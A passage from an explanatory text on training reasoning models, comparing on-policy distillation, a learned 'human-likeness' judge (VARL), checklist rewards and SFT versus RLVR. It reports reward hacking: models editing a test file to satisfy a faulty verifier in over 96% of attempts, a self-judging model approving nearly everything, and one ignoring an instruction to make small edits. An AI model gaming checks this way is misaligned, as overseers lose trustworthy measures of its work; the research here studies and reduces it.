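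In most stages, they also dropped problems that the model always or never solved. *MMVistaReason* (2026), a recipe for models that reason about images, follows the same principle. After SFT, the model succeeded in three to five of eight attempts on 84% of its reinforcement-learning problems.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation combines RLVR's use of the model's own rollouts with the detailed feedback of SFT. The model being trained, called the student, writes a rollout. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The token's advantage is

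log p_teacher − log p_student

so a token gets a negative weight if the teacher finds it less likely than the student did. On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

Suppose the student writes "14 × 12 = 158. 158 − 95 = 63" for the bakery problem. If the student gives the first 158 a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token's advantage is log(0.001/0.3) = −5.7. The final 63 gets almost no penalty, because it follows correctly from 158. An outcome reward would penalise every token in the rollout equally. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives a real example in which the teacher penalised the phrases that led to the student's mistake but not the wrong answer that followed from them.

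The same formula gives a meaningless phrase in the trace a large negative weight if the teacher would almost never write it, even when the rollout ends in the right answer. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's style, which makes its traces more readable only if the teacher's traces are readable.

The method can be much cheaper than RLVR. The developers of Qwen3 compared the two after the same initial SFT:

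| Further training | Processor hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. After SFT on 400,000 examples, the model scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The laboratory estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation the teacher would use to write the demonstrations, but neither figure includes the computation used to train the teacher. Nobody ran the longer SFT, so the estimate depends on extrapolating a trend.

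A verifier sometimes works better than a teacher. In Gernitis's experiment, 100 steps of on-policy distillation raised accuracy on MATH only to 43%, compared with 52% for an outcome reward. The teacher's solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens and the student had a limit of 1,536, so the student was learning a style too long for its limit. The outcome reward also trained the student directly for right answers, whereas distillation trained it only to resemble the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher score.

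### A judge that compares outputs with human work

Demonstrations can also supply part of the reward. In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduced a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). It trains a second model, the judge, alongside the first:

1. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, and the verifier checks them.
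2. The judge trains on human demonstrations and on the outputs that passed, and learns to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given text.
3. Each output's reward is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, multiplied by the judge's estimate.
4. GRPO updates the model, which then writes new outputs.

A correct answer that the judge rates 80% likely to be human-written gets a reward of 0.8, and one rated 30% likely gets 0.3. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of the judge's rating.

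Because the judge keeps training, it also discourages the model from overusing one style. Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's stories have an ominous tone, and the judge uses only tone to tell them apart. An ideal judge would rate an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17% likely to be human-written and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. Ominous stories would then receive less reward until the model wrote them as rarely as people do, when every story would be rated 50%.

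In an experiment on repairing Python programs, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as ordinary RLVR did, and made small edits like those of human programmers. The RLVR model tended to rewrite the whole program, although the prompt told it not to. SFT produced small edits but hardly improved accuracy. However, developers could have penalised large edits without a learned judge, because a program can measure the size of an edit.

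Stories have no such simple measure, and VARL's advantage is more useful there. Its win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%. Ordinary RLVR scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. Another language model replaced the verifier in this test, so neither method had a strictly verifiable reward.

The third test used number puzzles with a faulty verifier, which the model could satisfy by editing the test file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and cheated in about 1% of attempts. SFT followed by RLVR cheated in over 96%, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Cheating rose briefly during VARL's training, then fell, probably because the judge learned to recognise it as typical of the model being trained.

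VARL has practical drawbacks. Damani and colleagues found that training is prone to instability when two models change at once. A judge that read whole stories relied too much on their length, so the researchers gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. The judge also saw the repaired programs without their reasoning traces, so VARL made the final outputs more human but did not directly reward readable traces. Developers could show the judge the traces, but they would need suitable traces as demonstrations.

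### Checklists for tasks that are partly checkable

Many requests have several requirements, and no program can check them all. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each request into a list of yes-or-no questions. A verifier, also a language model, answers the questions for each response, and the reward is the share of requirements met. For example, if a request asks for a soup recipe that is under 200 words, contains no nuts and ends with a shopping list, a response that meets two of these three requirements earns a reward of 2/3.

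Under a strict pass-or-fail reward, a group of responses that all miss something would produce no update. With a checklist, the better responses in that group get positive weights. Averaging the checklist verdicts also reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5, but the average of four independent verdicts can't have one above 0.25. Real verdicts on the same response are rarely independent, so the actual reduction is smaller.

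Partial credit has the disadvantage of rewarding incomplete work. A model that always meets two easy requirements and meets a hard one 20% of the time has an average reward of 0.73, although only 20% of its responses meet all three. Adding more questions doesn't help if they are badly chosen or if the verifier approves responses it should reject.

Checklist rewards raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 percentage points. IFEval uses exact rules, so the improvement did not come just from satisfying the language-model verifier. When the model judged its own responses without safeguards, it learned to answer "yes" to nearly every question, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the model on correctly labelled verdicts and penalising indiscriminate approval.

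### Demonstrations for a model that rarely succeeds

When a model almost never succeeds, developers can put demonstrations in the prompt instead of training on them directly. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two solved examples to half of the prompts at the start of RLVR, then steadily reduced this share to zero. The examples help the model produce some early successes, which the reward can then reinforce.

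One test of adding examples to the training prompts used Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases, and a model that at first solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to write valid Q code 89% of the time, but it solved only 5.0% of the problems. With examples in the training prompts, it solved 26.3%, even though it had no examples during the test. The method doesn't always help. With another reinforcement-learning algorithm, accuracy on a matrix task fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. The experiments also compared the method only with ordinary RLVR, so SFT on the same examples might have worked as well.

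### How much does reinforcement learning add after SFT?

Developers often report the result of a whole training recipe, which makes it hard to tell how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Sagtani and Garg (2026) tried to isolate its contribution in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They created 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model must diagnose a failed training run from its settings and logs. A program marks each part of the answer and gives partial credit, so scores range from 0 to 1.

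In a pilot study with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one pass of SFT through 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO from the same starting model reached only 0.314. The researchers then documented a change to their research question before the main experiment. They would now study what GRPO adds after SFT.

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks outside the training distribution |
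|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 steps of GRPO | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the task types chosen in advance for the main comparison, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.51) and 0.33 points outside the training distribution (+0.02 to +0.68). The first result is compatible with no effect, and the second is a very small improvement.

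Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that SFT left mostly systematic errors. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the fine-tuned model had not mastered, all three attempts got the same score, and a GRPO group with identical scores would produce no update. The hypothesis is plausible, but three attempts are weak evidence about a group of eight. If a model gets one score 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three attempts agree 52% of the time and eight agree only 17% of the time. GRPO also sampled at a higher temperature than the test did, so its groups probably varied more than the three attempts suggest.

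The researchers make clear that the result can't be generalised far. Sixty steps used 7,680 rollouts, about 1/700 of the number used to train R1-Zero. The study used one small model, one training run and a low learning rate. The demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers. The tasks outside the training distribution were new variants of familiar faults rather than a different subject.

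Other studies found larger gains from RLVR after SFT, including 15 points on AIME in R1's second stage and 12.6 points in the Qwen3 comparison. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), GRPO made a fine-tuned model more accurate at forecasting events and brought its stated confidence close to its actual success rate. The examples used for SFT can also determine what reinforcement learning adds. In *Select and Improve*, three models did about equally well on arithmetic problems of two to five steps after SFT. After reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, only the model whose SFT examples mixed different ways of reasoning became nearly perfect.

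Sagtani and Garg advise comparing the final model with the fine-tuned one, and this advice still holds for longer runs. On their tasks outside the training distribution, the final model scored 51.8 points higher than the untrained model, but SFT accounted for 51.5 of those points.

### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each of four conditions. Many recipes use both methods because more than one condition usually applies.

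| Condition | If it holds | If it does not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations exist | Start with SFT, then measure what RLVR adds | Use RLVR if the model can find some solutions itself | 1,200 demonstrations raised the score from 0.311 to 0.785 (Sagtani and Garg); R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME without any |
| A reliable verifier exists | Use RLVR, in long runs if scores keep rising | Use SFT, a checklist, or a short run with a learned reward | A faulty verifier led to cheating in over 96% of attempts (Damani and colleagues); DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps |
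| The base model sometimes succeeds | Use RLVR on problems of medium difficulty | Start with SFT, or put examples in the training prompts | Examples in the prompts raised success in Q from 5.0% to 26.3% (Agashe and colleagues) |
| The wording of the trace matters | Use SFT on readable traces, and keep rewarding readability during RLVR | Reward only the result | Without a language reward, a model fine-tuned on readable traces still drifted into mixed languages (*DeepSeek-R1*) |
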